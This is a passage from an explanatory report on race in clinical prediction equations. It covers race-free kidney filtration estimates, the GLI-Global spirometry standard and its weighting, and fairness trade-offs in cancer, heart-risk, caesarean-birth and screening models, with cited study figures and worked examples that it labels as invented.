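Not everyone who favoured cystatin C wanted to combine it with creatinine. CKD-EPI had warned that using cystatin C alone might diagnose too many people with kidney disease. A commentary on NephJC, an online journal club for kidney specialists, called CKD-EPI's case for the combined equation convoluted and argued that the warning was more a criticism of using a fixed cutoff to define the disease than of the cystatin C equation.

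### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Europe has mostly kept the 2009 equation. The review *CYSTATIN C* reports that the European federation for laboratory medicine still supports using it without the adjustment for Black patients, because Black people make up a smaller share of the population there, and that the federation recommends more use of cystatin C. *Similar predictive performance and clinical utility of the Kidney Failure Risk Equation* also describes the 2009 equation as the one recommended in Europe.

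This version's estimates were too low by 7.1 for Black participants in CKD-EPI's mostly American and European test data. Yet it is the version we would choose using a sample representative of Europe, because it fits the majority best. It is unclear whether it is equally inaccurate for Black Europeans, since the American multiplier overestimated kidney function in some of them.

A European consortium, EKFC, has also developed race-free equations. According to *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity*, EKFC recruited Black participants in France, Ivory Coast and Congo, whereas CKD-EPI's Black participants were African Americans. In December 2026, GMJ News' *New kidney function equations show promise across ethnic groups* reported on a British cohort in which two newer equations, one of them from EKFC, were more accurate across ethnic groups, particularly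 for South Asian patients. The article adds that researchers still need to show that the equations improve patients' outcomes.

For many people the choice of creatinine equation makes little difference. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* compared the 2009 and 2021 equations in 21,617 adults in Amsterdam. The 2021 equation gave lower GFR estimates for residents of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin and slightly higher ones for everyone else, but the two equations agreed almost perfectly on who had kidney disease. Most people in a general population are far from any cutoff. The study had no measured GFR, so it cannot show whether either equation is accurate.

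*From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems in the United States have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly. Drug dosing has lagged behind diagnosis. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation and a group of pharmacy organisations were still calling for a nationwide move to race-free estimates in medication decisions (National Kidney Foundation, 2026). Many dosing rules rely on the 1976 Cockcroft-Gault equation, which never had a race term. Its developers derived it from 249 men in Canada, whose race they did not record.

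The use of cystatin C is spreading slowly. *Critical analysis of the estimated glomerular filtration rate* lists high cost, incomplete standardisation and a lack of routine use as the obstacles. In *Cystatin C and the Future of Kidney Function Assessment*, Halpern (2026) writes that it is becoming more common in guidelines and drug research, but that there is no unified approach to using it for dosing.

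Wider testing has also made it clearer how often the two substances give different estimates. *Cystatin C, Creatinine eGFR Gap Flags Higher Mortality, HF Risk* (Steinzor, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 821,327 outpatients. Depending on the cohort, 2.8% to 49.8% of patients had a cystatin C estimate at least 30% below their creatinine estimate. Over an average of 11 years, these patients had higher rates of death, cardiovascular disease and kidney failure.

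Patients with large gaps between their creatinine and cystatin C estimates may have lost muscle through illness, which lowers creatinine and makes the kidneys look healthier than they are. But these patients were also more likely to smoke and to have diabetes or lung disease, and some of these conditions may raise cystatin C directly. An association with later deaths therefore doesn't show which estimate was closer to the true filtration rate.

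Brooks (2026), in *eGFR Underestimates CKD in Patients with Cancer, Study Finds*, reports on a study that measured GFR directly in 1,200 patients with solid tumours. By direct measurement, 18.9% had chronic kidney disease, but only 10.2% did when GFR was estimated from creatinine. Doctors commonly reduce the dose of the chemotherapy drug cisplatin when GFR is between 45 and 60 and avoid the drug below 45, so an overestimate can expose a patient to a toxic dose. Adding cystatin C brought the estimates closer to the measured values, but agreement remained poor around the chemotherapy cutoffs.

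## Lung function standards and the choice of what is normal

Lung function costs far less to measure than kidney filtration, but a result means little without a standard for healthy lungs. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a new standard that uses existing measurements but removes race from the equation and changes how much each person in the data counts.

### From a breath to a z-score

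In a spirometry test, a patient breathes in deeply and blows into a machine as hard as possible. The machine records the total volume exhaled, or forced vital capacity (FVC), and the volume exhaled in the first second (FEV1). If FEV1 is low relative to FVC, the patient may have obstructed airways, as in asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). If both volumes are low but their ratio is normal, the cause could be stiff lungs, weak muscles or something else, and the patient usually needs more tests.

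Tall people and young adults blow out more air, so doctors compare the result with the expected volume from the reference equation. They report it as a percentage of that volume or as a z-score, which in its simplest form is

z = (measured volume − expected volume) / SD,

where SD is the standard deviation among healthy people of the same age, sex and height. The published equations add a correction for skewed data. The lower limit of normal, at the 5th percentile, is a z-score of about −1.64, and some people with lung disease score above it.

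Suppose that healthy White men of a certain age and height have an average FEV1 of 4.0 litres and healthy Black men 3.4 litres, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. These numbers are invented, but *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* reports a real gap of 12–15% at the same age, sex and height. A Black man of that age and height has an FEV1 of 2.8 litres. His z-score is −1.2 by the Black average, which is normal, and −2.4 by the White average, which is clearly abnormal.

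Aaron Baugh, a lung specialist in San Francisco, described a similar case in Harvard Public Health's *Researchers tried to fix a racist lung test. It got complicated*. A worker with severe symptoms came in for a disability assessment, but the spirometer rated his lung function normal for a Black man. When he told his doctors that one of his parents was White, they changed his race in the system, and the same test showed significant disability.

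### Why there is no true label

Nobody can measure the lung function a sick person would have had if healthy, so developers base the reference equation on volunteers who have never smoked and have no known lung disease. They then check the equation on other volunteers who meet the same criteria.

But a volunteer who grew up in polluted air may have lost some lung capacity without noticing symptoms, and neither the screening nor the check would reveal it. The check is also not a fair test of a race-free equation. Adibi and Sadatsafavi point out that such an equation is miscalibrated within each racial group by design, so it would fail the check however good a standard it was.

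For decades, doctors mostly assumed that the racial gap in lung function was harmless. Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues (2025), in *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity*, trace much of this assumption to a 1974 study of 244 men who worked with asbestos. In that study, Rossiter and Weill emphasised differences in chest size and wrote that social and economic factors "may be unimportant", because other studies had also found a large gap. But those findings do not show what causes the gap.

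A common version of the body-build explanation is that Black people have smaller chests relative to their standing height. *A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements* (2023), the paper that introduced the new standard, tested this with data on 6,984 Americans. Adding sitting height made the equations slightly more precise but did not explain the differences between racial groups. This result weakens the explanation but does not rule it out, because some other measure of the chest might account for the differences.

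### The same measurements with new weights

The previous standard, GLI-2012, came from the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research collaboration. The Initiative pooled measurements from about 74,000 people, whom it classed as European (77.4%), Southeast Asian (11.1%), Northeast Asian (6.7%) or African American (4.8%). Each group had its own set of expected values. For anyone else, doctors could use a fifth set, called "Other", which was the average of the four.

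The new standard, GLI-Global, uses the same people and statistical method but leaves race out of the inputs. Its developers weighted each participant by the inverse of their group's share of the data, so that the four groups count equally. An African American participant therefore counts about 16 times as much as a European one. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* notes that "race neutral" describes how a doctor selects the equation, because the equation itself is a composite of race-specific ones.

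To show the effect of the weights, the example now includes two invented averages, 3.95 litres for Northeast Asian men and 3.74 litres for Southeast Asian men of the same age and height. The table keeps the standard deviation at 0.5 litres throughout, although GLI-Global actually has wider limits of normal because it mixes the groups.

| Standard | Expected FEV1 (litres) | Lower limit of normal (litres) |
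|---|---|---|
| Black average | 3.40 | 2.58 |
| Race-free, each group counts equally | 3.77 | 2.95 |
| Race-free, each participant counts equally | 3.94 | 3.12 |
| White average | 4.00 | 3.18 |

The man who blew out 2.8 litres is normal only by the Black average. If he had blown out 3.0 litres, he would be normal by the standard that weights each group equally but abnormal by the one that weights each participant equally. These two standards apply to patients regardless of race and use the same measurements, so whether he is classed as abnormal depends only on the choice of weights.

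With measured kidney filtration, researchers could see how each set of weights divided the error between groups, but they have no true value for normal lung function to compare with. A representative sample does not avoid the choice of what is normal, because a sample representing the United States would give a different answer from one representing the world.

Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that the developers consider the effect of the weights minimal. In the invented example, the effect is about 4% of the expected volume, which would not matter for most patients but would matter for those near a cutoff. The groups are rather arbitrary. The African American data came only from the United States, and at some sites the investigators had assigned the same race to everyone.

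Graham, Marcoux and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anomalous Differences Between the Global Lung Function Initiative 2023 and 2012 Spirometry* that the developers gave each group one weight for all ages, although the mix of groups changed with age. Europeans, who had the largest volumes, dominated the data among young children and older adults. The data included no Northeast Asian children under 10 and only one Northeast Asian man aged 90 to 95.

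As a result, the expected FVC for women over 78 and men over 91 is higher than it was for any of the four groups under GLI-2012, which would be impossible if it were a true average of the four. Graham and colleagues recommend using the old "Other" values, which avoid this problem. They also call for more data from the oldest people and from Africa and South America. More data would help with the distortion by age, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each group.

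### What the average implies about causes

The developers did not set out to estimate how much of the racial gap comes from harmful exposures. But Adibi and Sadatsafavi show that any race-free average carries an assumption about this, and they calculate what it is. They write a person's lung function as

LF = LF* − D,

where LF* is the lung function the person would have had without harmful social and environmental exposures, and D is the deficit those exposures caused. The gap between the White and Black averages may then reflect a difference in LF*, a difference in D, or both. The share due to exposures is

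φ = (average D in Black people − average D in White people) / (White average − Black average).

If φ is 0, exposures explain none of the gap, and a separate Black standard is right. If φ is 1, they explain all of it, and Black patients should have the same standard as White patients. For a race-free standard, the implied value is

φ = (GLI-Global − GLI-2012 for Black people) / (GLI-2012 for White people − GLI-2012 for Black people),

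where each term is the expected volume at the same age, sex and height. In the invented example this is (3.77 − 3.40) / (4.00 − 3.40), or 62%.

Adibi and Sadatsafavi used data on 9,878 adults from a national health survey, 2,089 of them Black, to estimate the share (φ) of racial gaps in lung function that GLI-Global implicitly attributes to social determinants of health. The values that best reproduced GLI-Global's z-scores were 62% for the Black–White gap and 39% for the Asian–White gap. They compare these figures with an earlier study, also led by Adibi, which attributed 26.3% of the Black–White gap and 6.6% of the Asian–White gap to social determinants.

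If those estimates are right, GLI-Global overcorrects. With φ at 26.3%, the expected value in the example would be 3.56 litres and the lower limit 2.74, so the man's 2.8 litres would be normal. The estimates suggest that GLI-2012 was also wrong, but by less. For Black adults, it is off by 26 percentage points of the gap, compared with 36 for GLI-Global. GLI-Global would be the more accurate of the two if exposures caused more than 31% of the gap.

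The true share could well be above 31%, because a study can only attribute the gap to recorded exposures, and a mother's nutrition during pregnancy or the air in a childhood home can also affect adult lungs. The 26.3% comes from the same survey Adibi and Sadatsafavi used for the 62%, so it needs checking in other data. The 62% is more secure because it describes how the equation works, not what causes the gap.

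The framework also shows a weakness of GLI-Global that does not depend on the true value of φ. Averaging raises the expected value for Black patients and lowers it for White patients, but harmful exposures justify only the first change. In the example, a White man who blows out 3.1 litres is abnormal by the White average and normal by the race-free one, although his own exposures have not changed.

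### Tests against deaths and symptoms

Researchers have compared the standards by how well their scores predict outcomes such as death, hospital stays and breathlessness. Adibi and Sadatsafavi note that a large 2024 comparison led by James Diao found similar accuracy for GLI-2012 and GLI-Global across 11 outcomes. Some people take results like this as evidence that medicine can drop race without drawbacks.

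Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested whether this kind of evidence can validate a standard. They added a plainly flawed equation that gives everyone the same expected FEV1, whatever their age, sex or height. They scored survey participants who had smoked, had a respiratory diagnosis or had symptoms. The table shows how often a randomly chosen person with the outcome had a worse score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

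| Outcome | GLI-2012 | GLI-Global | Same expected value for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 10 years | 0.604 | 0.640 | 0.787 |
| Death within 30 years | 0.568 | 0.592 | 0.747 |
| Overnight hospital stay in past year | 0.560 | 0.568 | 0.597 |
| Breathlessness on exertion | 0.643 | 0.649 | 0.653 |
| Wheezing in past year | 0.599 | 0.605 | 0.597 |

The flawed equation predicted death far better than either real standard and predicted symptoms about as well as they did. This is probably because its scores are just raw volumes, which fall with age, and old people die sooner. A doctor who used it would classify many healthy 80-year-olds as having lung disease. Death is therefore a poor proxy label for a standard of normal, because choosing the equation that predicts it best would lead to a bad standard.

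A better test is whether patients of different races with the same score have the same outlook. This is the calibration test from the hospital audit, with a later health outcome in place of illness. In 2012, Burney and Hooper found that Black and White Americans with the same FVC had the same risk of death. Gaffney and colleagues later found that the higher death rate among Black participants in another survey disappeared after they adjusted for FVC in litres. Race-specific scores failed this test. Slides on New York City's website show that Black men had higher mortality than White men with the same race-specific percentage of expected FVC.

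There is similar evidence for children. *Comparison of Race-Neutral versus Race-Specific Spirometry Equations for Evaluation of Child Asthma* found that Black and Hispanic children had more asthma diagnoses and emergency visits than White children with the same FEV1 score. The outcomes were more uniform across groups when the researchers used GLI-Global.

*A cohort study of forced vital capacity, airway obstruction, and survival* (Burney, Bagkeris and colleagues, 2026) extended the research on deaths beyond the United States. The study followed 9,927 adults in countries including Malawi, India, Jamaica and Norway for about nine years, during which 1,120 died. Each extra litre of forced vital capacity was associated with a death rate 48% lower in men and 41% lower in women, after adjustment for age, smoking, height and weight. These associations did not differ significantly between world regions,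 and Burney and colleagues conclude that regional adjustments are inappropriate for judging a patient's prognosis.

The regional comparison is weaker evidence than the American studies because it measures how steeply the death rate falls as volume rises within each place. That slope could be the same everywhere even if people with equal volumes had very different risks of death in Malawi and Norway.

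Equal prognosis at equal lung volume in the American studies is a good reason to use one standard for prognosis, but it does not prove that the smaller average volumes of Black Americans are due to disease. Suppose those smaller volumes were harmless, but poverty and worse medical care shortened Black Americans' lives. A Black man with 3.4 litres would then have healthier lungs than a White man with 3.4 litres, but a higher risk of dying from other causes. The two effects could roughly cancel, leaving the men with about the same overall risk of death.

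It also does not help anyone choose the weights. Adibi and Sadatsafavi point out that raw volumes, the averaged standard and a White standard applied to everyone all pass this test, and only race-specific scores fail it.

### Whom the new standard reclassifies

Diao's team also projected that up to 12.5 million people could receive a different classification of their breathing if the United States switched completely from GLI-2012 to GLI-Global, Harvard Public Health reported. The table gives the team's projected net changes for Black and White people.

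| Classification or payment | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Low volumes without obstruction | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Moderate to severe COPD | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Lungs that could disqualify them from firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Moderate to severe impairment rating | 638,000 more | 938,000 fewer |
| Veterans' disability payments per year | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

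Findings of low volumes without obstruction would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among White people. The new standard can change these findings so much and still predict outcomes about as well as the old one because it mostly moves people relative to a fixed cutoff. It lowers nearly every Black patient's score, which hardly changes their order. At the lower limit of normal, it flags more Black patients and fewer White patients, both among those who have respiratory problems and among those who don't.

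These are projections for the whole population, most of whom will never take the test or apply to be firefighters. Hospitals that switched early saw less change. The University of Colorado adopted a similar race-free standard in 2022, and a survey of about 250 patients there found little change in who was eligible for a transplant. Doctors can also use scans, symptoms and other tests, while an official who sets disability payments may have only the spirometry result and a chart of cutoffs.

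### Treatment, jobs and compensation

The man who blew out 2.8 litres reached 82% of the volume expected using the Black average and 74% using the race-neutral one. The lower figure makes him more likely to get treatment. An FEV1 of 71–80% of the expected value also qualifies a US veteran for a 10% disability rating. But if he wants to be a firefighter, the same figure could keep him from being hired.

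Race adjustment has also had opposite effects in the past. In 1978 the federal workplace safety agency required it in tests of workers exposed to cotton dust, to stop employers from turning away Black applicants because of their lower average lung volumes. Khazanchi and colleagues report that in the 1990s the manufacturer Owens Corning used it to argue that Black workers with asbestos-related lung damage were not impaired enough to join a lawsuit. A Maryland judge rejected the argument in 1999.

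The conflict does not come from a flaw in either equation. An employer who wants a cutoff to exclude equal shares of Black and White applicants needs scores with the same distribution in both groups. Race-specific scores roughly have this property, which researchers on fairness call independence. A doctor needs a given score to imply the same outlook for every patient, a property called sufficiency. If Y is an outcome, such as death within ten years, and S is the score, then under both conditions

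P(Y | Black) = Σ P(Y | S) × P(S | Black) = Σ P(Y | S) × P(S | White) = P(Y | White),

where the sums run over all values of the score. Both conditions can therefore hold only if the outcome is equally common in the two groups. Often it is not. In the US survey data analysed in *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*, 33.7% of Black people aged 40 or over reported breathlessness, compared with 29.3% of White people. No choice of sample or weights can give both the employer and the doctor what they need.

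Even within medicine, a lower score is not always good for the patient. Surgeons use spirometry to judge whether a patient can survive having part of a lung removed to treat cancer. A 2023 study suggested that surgeons using the race-free standard would be less likely to recommend surgery for Black patients. Because of this, the Veterans Health Administration, which had switched about 30% of its lung laboratories to the new standard, paused the change in January 2024. Other doctors replied that the old standard may have led to operations on Black patients whose lungs were too weak.

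One solution is to stop using standards of normal lung function to answer questions that are not about disease. An employer wants to know whether an applicant can do the job, and spirometry is a weak proxy for that. Khazanchi and colleagues cite early studies in which exercise capacity estimated from FEV1 differed from measured capacity by as much as 150%. They recommend assessing overall function and giving more weight to symptoms and to events such as needing extra oxygen. US Social Security already uses a single table for all races when it decides whether someone is too ill to work.

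Other rules have been slow to change. In July 2024 the panel behind the American Medical Association's impairment guides, which most US states use for workers' compensation, agreed to recommend GLI-Global. A year later the change had not appeared in the guides, and three federal agencies still required race-based equations in some programmes. Khazanchi and colleagues suggest a phased transition for workers who would lose payments, though they argue that the old ratings were no more accurate than the new ones.

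### The case for each standard

The race-specific standard describes healthy volunteers in each group more accurately than GLI-Global does, and the share of the gap it implicitly attributes to exposures is closer to the available estimates. It also avoids excluding Black applicants from jobs because of a difference that may be harmless, and surveys suggest that the public objects less than many doctors do to using race in equations. But it depends on a crude classification, as Baugh's patient found, and it can make preventable damage look normal.

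The averaged standard gives the same result to people of the same age, sex, height and lung volume, which fits the evidence on prognosis. That seems the stronger argument when deciding whom to investigate or treat, because a doctor can follow up a false alarm with more tests, while a patient with a normal result may never get any. The argument is weaker for White patients, because the averaged standard makes disease easier to miss in them. It is weakest where a single cutoff decides whether someone gets a job or a payment and nobody does further tests.

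Some of GLI-Global's developers accept much of this. Their original paper says that doctors should consider symptoms and medical history when using the equations for clinical, employment or insurance decisions. In *Author Reply*, Cooper and Stanojevic (2026) write that all reference equations have limitations and that the field needs to re-evaluate decisions based on thresholds. They also call for studies in diverse and globally representative populations to find out which causes of poor lung function people can change. Such studies would have to record early-life exposures as well as lung volumes, because more volume measurements alone cannot separate LF* from D.

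## Studies in which better data or a race term improved prediction

Researchers can check a prediction of death, cancer or a heart attack against hospital records, but they can't check a standard for normal lungs that way. When the recorded outcome is close to what doctors want to predict, the make-up of the sample or whether the model includes race can matter more than the choice of label.

### When more records help

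*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) argues that developers should often respond to unequal error rates by collecting more data. Earlier researchers often adjusted the model instead to make its error rates more equal, which can make it less accurate. Chen and colleagues object most to methods that equalise errors by randomising some predictions, which they consider unethical when the model is predicting how ill a patient is.

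They split a model's average error in each group into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance.

Only better inputs can reduce noise. Bias and variance correspond to the sampling part of the earlier error formula. Statistical bias is the error of a model too simple to fit the group's data, and a more flexible model reduces it. Variance comes from learning from one limited sample, and more records from the group reduce it.

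To estimate how much more data would help, the researchers trained models on samples of increasing size and fitted the curve

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

for each group, where n is the number of training records. The first term shrinks as n grows, but δ does not. If δ differs between two groups, some of the gap will remain however many records the developers collect.

More data helped most with a model that predicted book ratings from review text. Its squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men, and the researchers estimate that more reviews from the less represented gender could remove the gap.

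More data had mixed results for predicting income. The model missed different shares of high-earning men and women, and this gap fell by 40% when it had 10,000 census records instead of 1,000. But the fitted curves imply that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited data. They also imply an 8-point gap in how often the model would wrongly label men and women as high earners, close to the existing gap (11.1% for men and 3.3% for women). Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest using more detailed job categories, which would be a new input.

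They also predicted hospital deaths from the notes of 25,879 intensive care patients. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, though they made up only 3% of the sample and white patients made up 71%. A group's share of the data can therefore be a poor guide to how accurate a model is for that group.

All of these errors are measured against the label, and Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude historical bias in labels. Li and colleagues later treated income of this kind as a biased proxy for what women contribute to the economy. If they are right, closing the gap in income predictions would only make the model better at reproducing that bias.

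*Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) gives two medical examples of sampling bias. Polygenic scores, which estimate disease risk from many genetic variants, are based largely on European populations and generally perform very poorly in others. The Framingham heart study recruited from a racially homogeneous town in Massachusetts, and its risk score can lead doctors to treat some ethnic minorities too much or too little. The Framingham example is less clear-cut, because Coots and colleagues report that the score predicted coronary heart disease reasonably well in Black patients. They attribute more of the problem to the score's label, which left out heart failure.

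### Family history and colorectal cancer

A race term can also help when an input is less reliable in one group. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, tested this with family history of colorectal cancer. Doctors ask Black patients about it less reliably, and Black patients are less likely to know the answer, so "no family history" in a Black patient's record is weaker evidence of low risk.

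The data covered 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 in the southeastern United States. Most had joined the study at community health centres, and 69% were Black. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history of colorectal cancer (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely not to know their family history (7.2% against 4.4%). But they were slightly more likely to develop colorectal cancer within ten years (1.5% against 1.3%).

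Among White participants of the same age, those who reported a family history had 1.74 times the odds of cancer (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.38). Among Black participants, the odds ratio was 0.98 (0.72 to 1.29), so a reported family history did not help predict cancer.

The researchers then compared two models that used age, sex, family history, screening history and lifestyle. One also used race and weighted family history differently for Black and White participants. The figures in the table are products of the published odds ratios and show how each model scores people who are otherwise alike.

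| Participant | Odds in the model without race | Odds in the model with race |
|---|---|---|
| White, no reported family history | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| White, reported family history | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no reported family history | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Black, reported family history | 1.26 | 1.40 |

The model without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. Adding race improved calibration in both groups and raised the Black share of the half of participants with higher predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. If doctors used the model with race to choose whom to screen, they would screen more Black patients. Ranking improved only slightly, with the chance that a Black participant who developed cancer had a higher score than one who did not rising from 60.8% to 61.1%.

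It is less clear that poor family history records explain these results. More than nine in ten participants reported no family history, and for them the main change was the figure of 1.38 for Black participants. Zink and colleagues attribute this figure to several causes, including unequal access to screening and care. An ordinary race term would probably have moved many of the same people into the high-risk group even if family histories had been recorded perfectly.

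Underreporting alone also cannot explain why family history predicted nothing in Black participants. Suppose a true family history raises risk 1.8-fold in both groups, and everyone who reports one really has one. If a share q of the other Black participants have a family history they did not report, the ratio of risks between the two sets of people is

1.8 / (1 + 0.8q).

This falls to the model's estimate of 1.02 for Black participants only if q is 96%. Even a fall to 1.34, the top of the confidence interval, would require q to be 43%. Some people may have reported a family history they did not have, or the true difference between the groups may be smaller than the estimates suggest. The researchers acknowledge that other kinds of misreporting could contribute. Their results held when they added income, education and insurance, and when they changed how they coded family history and cancer.

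Whatever the reason, a model that gives family history the same weight in everyone fits these data worse than one that lets the weight vary by race. But this finding depends on a label that records most cancers in both groups, and Zink and colleagues warn that a race term may not help when the label is biased. A better input might also make the race term unnecessary, as cystatin C mostly did in estimates of kidney function.

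### What changed in the heart equations

American doctors use heart risk equations to decide whom to offer statins and blood pressure drugs. The Pooled Cohort Equations of 2013 were trained on more diverse data than earlier scores and had separate versions for Black and White patients. According to Coots and colleagues, they predicted first heart attacks and strokes in Black patients better than the earlier scores did.

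Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026) report in *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* that the 2013 equations now overestimate risk by 40–80%. The American Heart Association published PREVENT in 2023 to replace them. *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment and Lipid-Lowering Therapy Recommendations in Primary Prevention* reports that PREVENT's developers used data from 3.28 million people in 25 datasets, with baseline data from 1992 to 2017, and tested it on another 3.33 million people.

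PREVENT is the closest recent medical example of broader data improving a prediction. Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations*, tested it on fatal events in a sample representing 172.9 million Americans. PREVENT ranked people by risk more accurately than the 2013 equations and was better calibrated. But besides broadening the sample, its developers had also changed the inputs and the method, and dropped race.

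The studies do allow some of these changes to be told apart:

- **Newer data.** PREVENT's estimates for heart attack and stroke are about 40–50% lower than the old ones. Dropping race mostly moves predicted risk from one group to another, so it is unlikely to have caused such a large overall fall. Coots and colleagues note that the old equations overestimated risk in every racial group, which researchers attribute to changes in risk factors such as smoking and to better care.
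- **Deaths from other causes.** *Novel prediction equations for absolute risk assessment* explains that PREVENT adjusts for these. This also lowers the estimates, because someone who dies of cancer cannot have a heart attack later.
- **Heart failure.** PREVENT has separate equations for heart attack and stroke, for heart failure, and for all of them together. The statin guideline uses the first, so adding heart failure as an outcome cannot explain any change in who qualifies for statins.
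- **Kidney measurements.** Khan, Matsushita and Sang (2024), in *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, report the effect of adding a urine protein test for patients with very high levels. A measure of calibration improved from 1.39 to 1.05, where 1 is perfect.
- **Race.** The estimates fell more for Black patients than for others. Dropping the race-specific versions may be part of the reason, but none of these studies isolates it. A clean test would refit PREVENT on the same people with race included.

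The American Heart Association's *PREVENT Equations Frequently Asked Questions* states that predicted risk closely matches observed risk in all racial and ethnic groups. If so, race may have had little to add beyond the equations' other inputs. Dropping race from the creatinine-based kidney equation, however, more than doubled the gap in error between groups.

### Who qualifies for treatment

Lower estimates mean fewer patients qualify if the treatment threshold stays the same. In 2024 James Diao and colleagues applied PREVENT to the guidelines then in force and found that about 14.3 million fewer adults would have qualified for statins, as Gotkine (2024) reported in *PREVENT Equations Reclassify U.S. Adults to Lower ASCVD Risk*. Across statins and blood pressure drugs, the change would have affected about 17 million people, with a larger proportion of Black adults affected than of White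 adults.

In *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup*, the average ten-year risk of Vanderbilt primary care patients was 7.5% by the old equations and 3.6% by PREVENT. Among those not already taking statins, the number who qualified for them fell by 78%.

The guideline writers responded by lowering the thresholds for treatment. Doctors had generally recommended statins at a ten-year risk of 7.5% or more. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (2026) adopted PREVENT. It recommends treatment from a risk of 5% and describes treatment as reasonable from 3%, according to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*. Part of the reason is that trials found a net benefit from statins at event rates of 3% or more, according to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (2026).

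Spitz and colleagues estimate that the share of adults aged 30 to 79 who qualify for statins rose from 39.8% to 54.3%, an increase of 11.2 million people. The new guideline also uses 30-year risk and recommends statins for more people with kidney disease, so the equation was only one cause of the increase. They estimate that roughly 1.1 million Black adults gained eligibility and 0.3 million lost it. The second number is very rough because only 80 survey participants of any race lost eligibility.

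The 2025 guideline for high blood pressure, the other one to use PREVENT by late 2026, lowered the risk threshold for people with mildly raised blood pressure from 10% to 7.5% and counts heart failure as part of that risk. Metlock, Nriagu and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Thresholds*, found that the share of adults who qualified for drugs barely changed, from 36.4% to 36.6%. In both guidelines, the choice of threshold strongly affected how many people would get treatment.

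### Births after a caesarean

The calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean predicts whether a woman who attempts labour will give birth vaginally. That outcome depends partly on when the doctor decides to stop waiting and operate.

Suppose 100 women in each of two groups attempt labour, and 80 in each would give birth vaginally if their doctors waited long enough. The doctors wait in group A but operate early on 10 of those 80 women in group B. The recorded success rates are 80% and 70%. A model with a term for group would fit these records better than one without it, and more records from the same hospitals would show the same difference.

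The 70% prediction is correct if the woman will have the same doctors and they will behave the same way, but it is wrong if she wants to know what her body could do if her doctors were more patient. If the lower number discourages her from trying, the calculator also helps preserve the difference it measured.

These numbers are invented. Coots and colleagues suggest that race in the real calculator may stand in for medical factors, income, education and access to care. The developers have since published a version without race that is about as accurate overall. They did not report its accuracy by racial group, so it is unclear whether the new version shifted errors between groups, as happened with the kidney equation.

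### Why two societies kept race

The size of the race terms helps explain why the societies behind the thoracic surgery and fracture calculators thought dropping race would reduce accuracy too much. When the fracture calculator estimates a White woman's risk at 20%, it gives a Black woman with the same answers a risk of 8.6%. If this difference is real, using one estimate for both would lead doctors to give drugs to Black women who don't need them, withhold drugs from White women who do, or both. In the surgery calculator, the race term raised a Black patient's estimated risk of death in one low-risk operation by about a fifth. Without it, the patient might agree to the operation while underestimating the danger.

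Paulus and Kent make a more general argument for this position. When a patient and a doctor weigh the benefits and harms of a treatment, both want the most accurate prediction. If including race improves that prediction, leaving it out leads to worse decisions, often especially for minorities, because the model then mostly reflects the majority. Rationing is different, because every patient wants a high score. Paulus and Kent think using race to allocate scarce care is probably unethical even if it improves accuracy. They note that doctors use the kidney equation both to ration transplants and to choose drug doses, so both arguments apply to it.

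The argument works only if the label is sound. Deaths after surgery are easy to count, but if Black patients die more often because they go to worse hospitals, the race term partly measures hospital quality. The model would then overestimate the risk of death for a Black patient at an excellent hospital. Paulus and Kent accept that a race term does not fix label bias, and recommend choosing a better label.

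### Judging predictions by their benefits

Coots and colleagues argue that an algorithm's fairness depends on its consequences for patients. They think critics put too much weight on whether an algorithm uses race or recommends treatment equally often in each group.

Their main example is lung cancer screening, which they assume benefits people with a risk above 2%. In data from a large trial, 74% of Black participants were above that level, compared with 62% of White, 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian participants. To screen every group at the White rate, doctors would have to raise the threshold to about 2.6% for Black patients and lower it to 1.2% for Hispanic and Asian patients. Some Black patients would then miss a scan likely to help them, and some Hispanic and Asian patients would have one likely to do more harm than good.

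The same approach can also weaken the case for a race term. Coots and colleagues compared diabetes models with and without race. The model without race was badly calibrated, but both models gave 94% of people the same screening advice. Using race increased the total benefit, measured against screening nobody, by only 0.2%.

The reason is that most people whose advice changed were close to the threshold. Suppose detecting a case is worth B and a test costs c. Screening someone with risk r has an expected net benefit of

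r × B − c.

The net benefit of screening is zero at the threshold, so a threshold of 1.5% means c = 0.015B. Failing to screen someone with a risk of 1.6% loses 0.001B, while failing to screen someone with a risk of 10% loses 85 times as much. A model can therefore make many small errors near the threshold with little loss of benefit.

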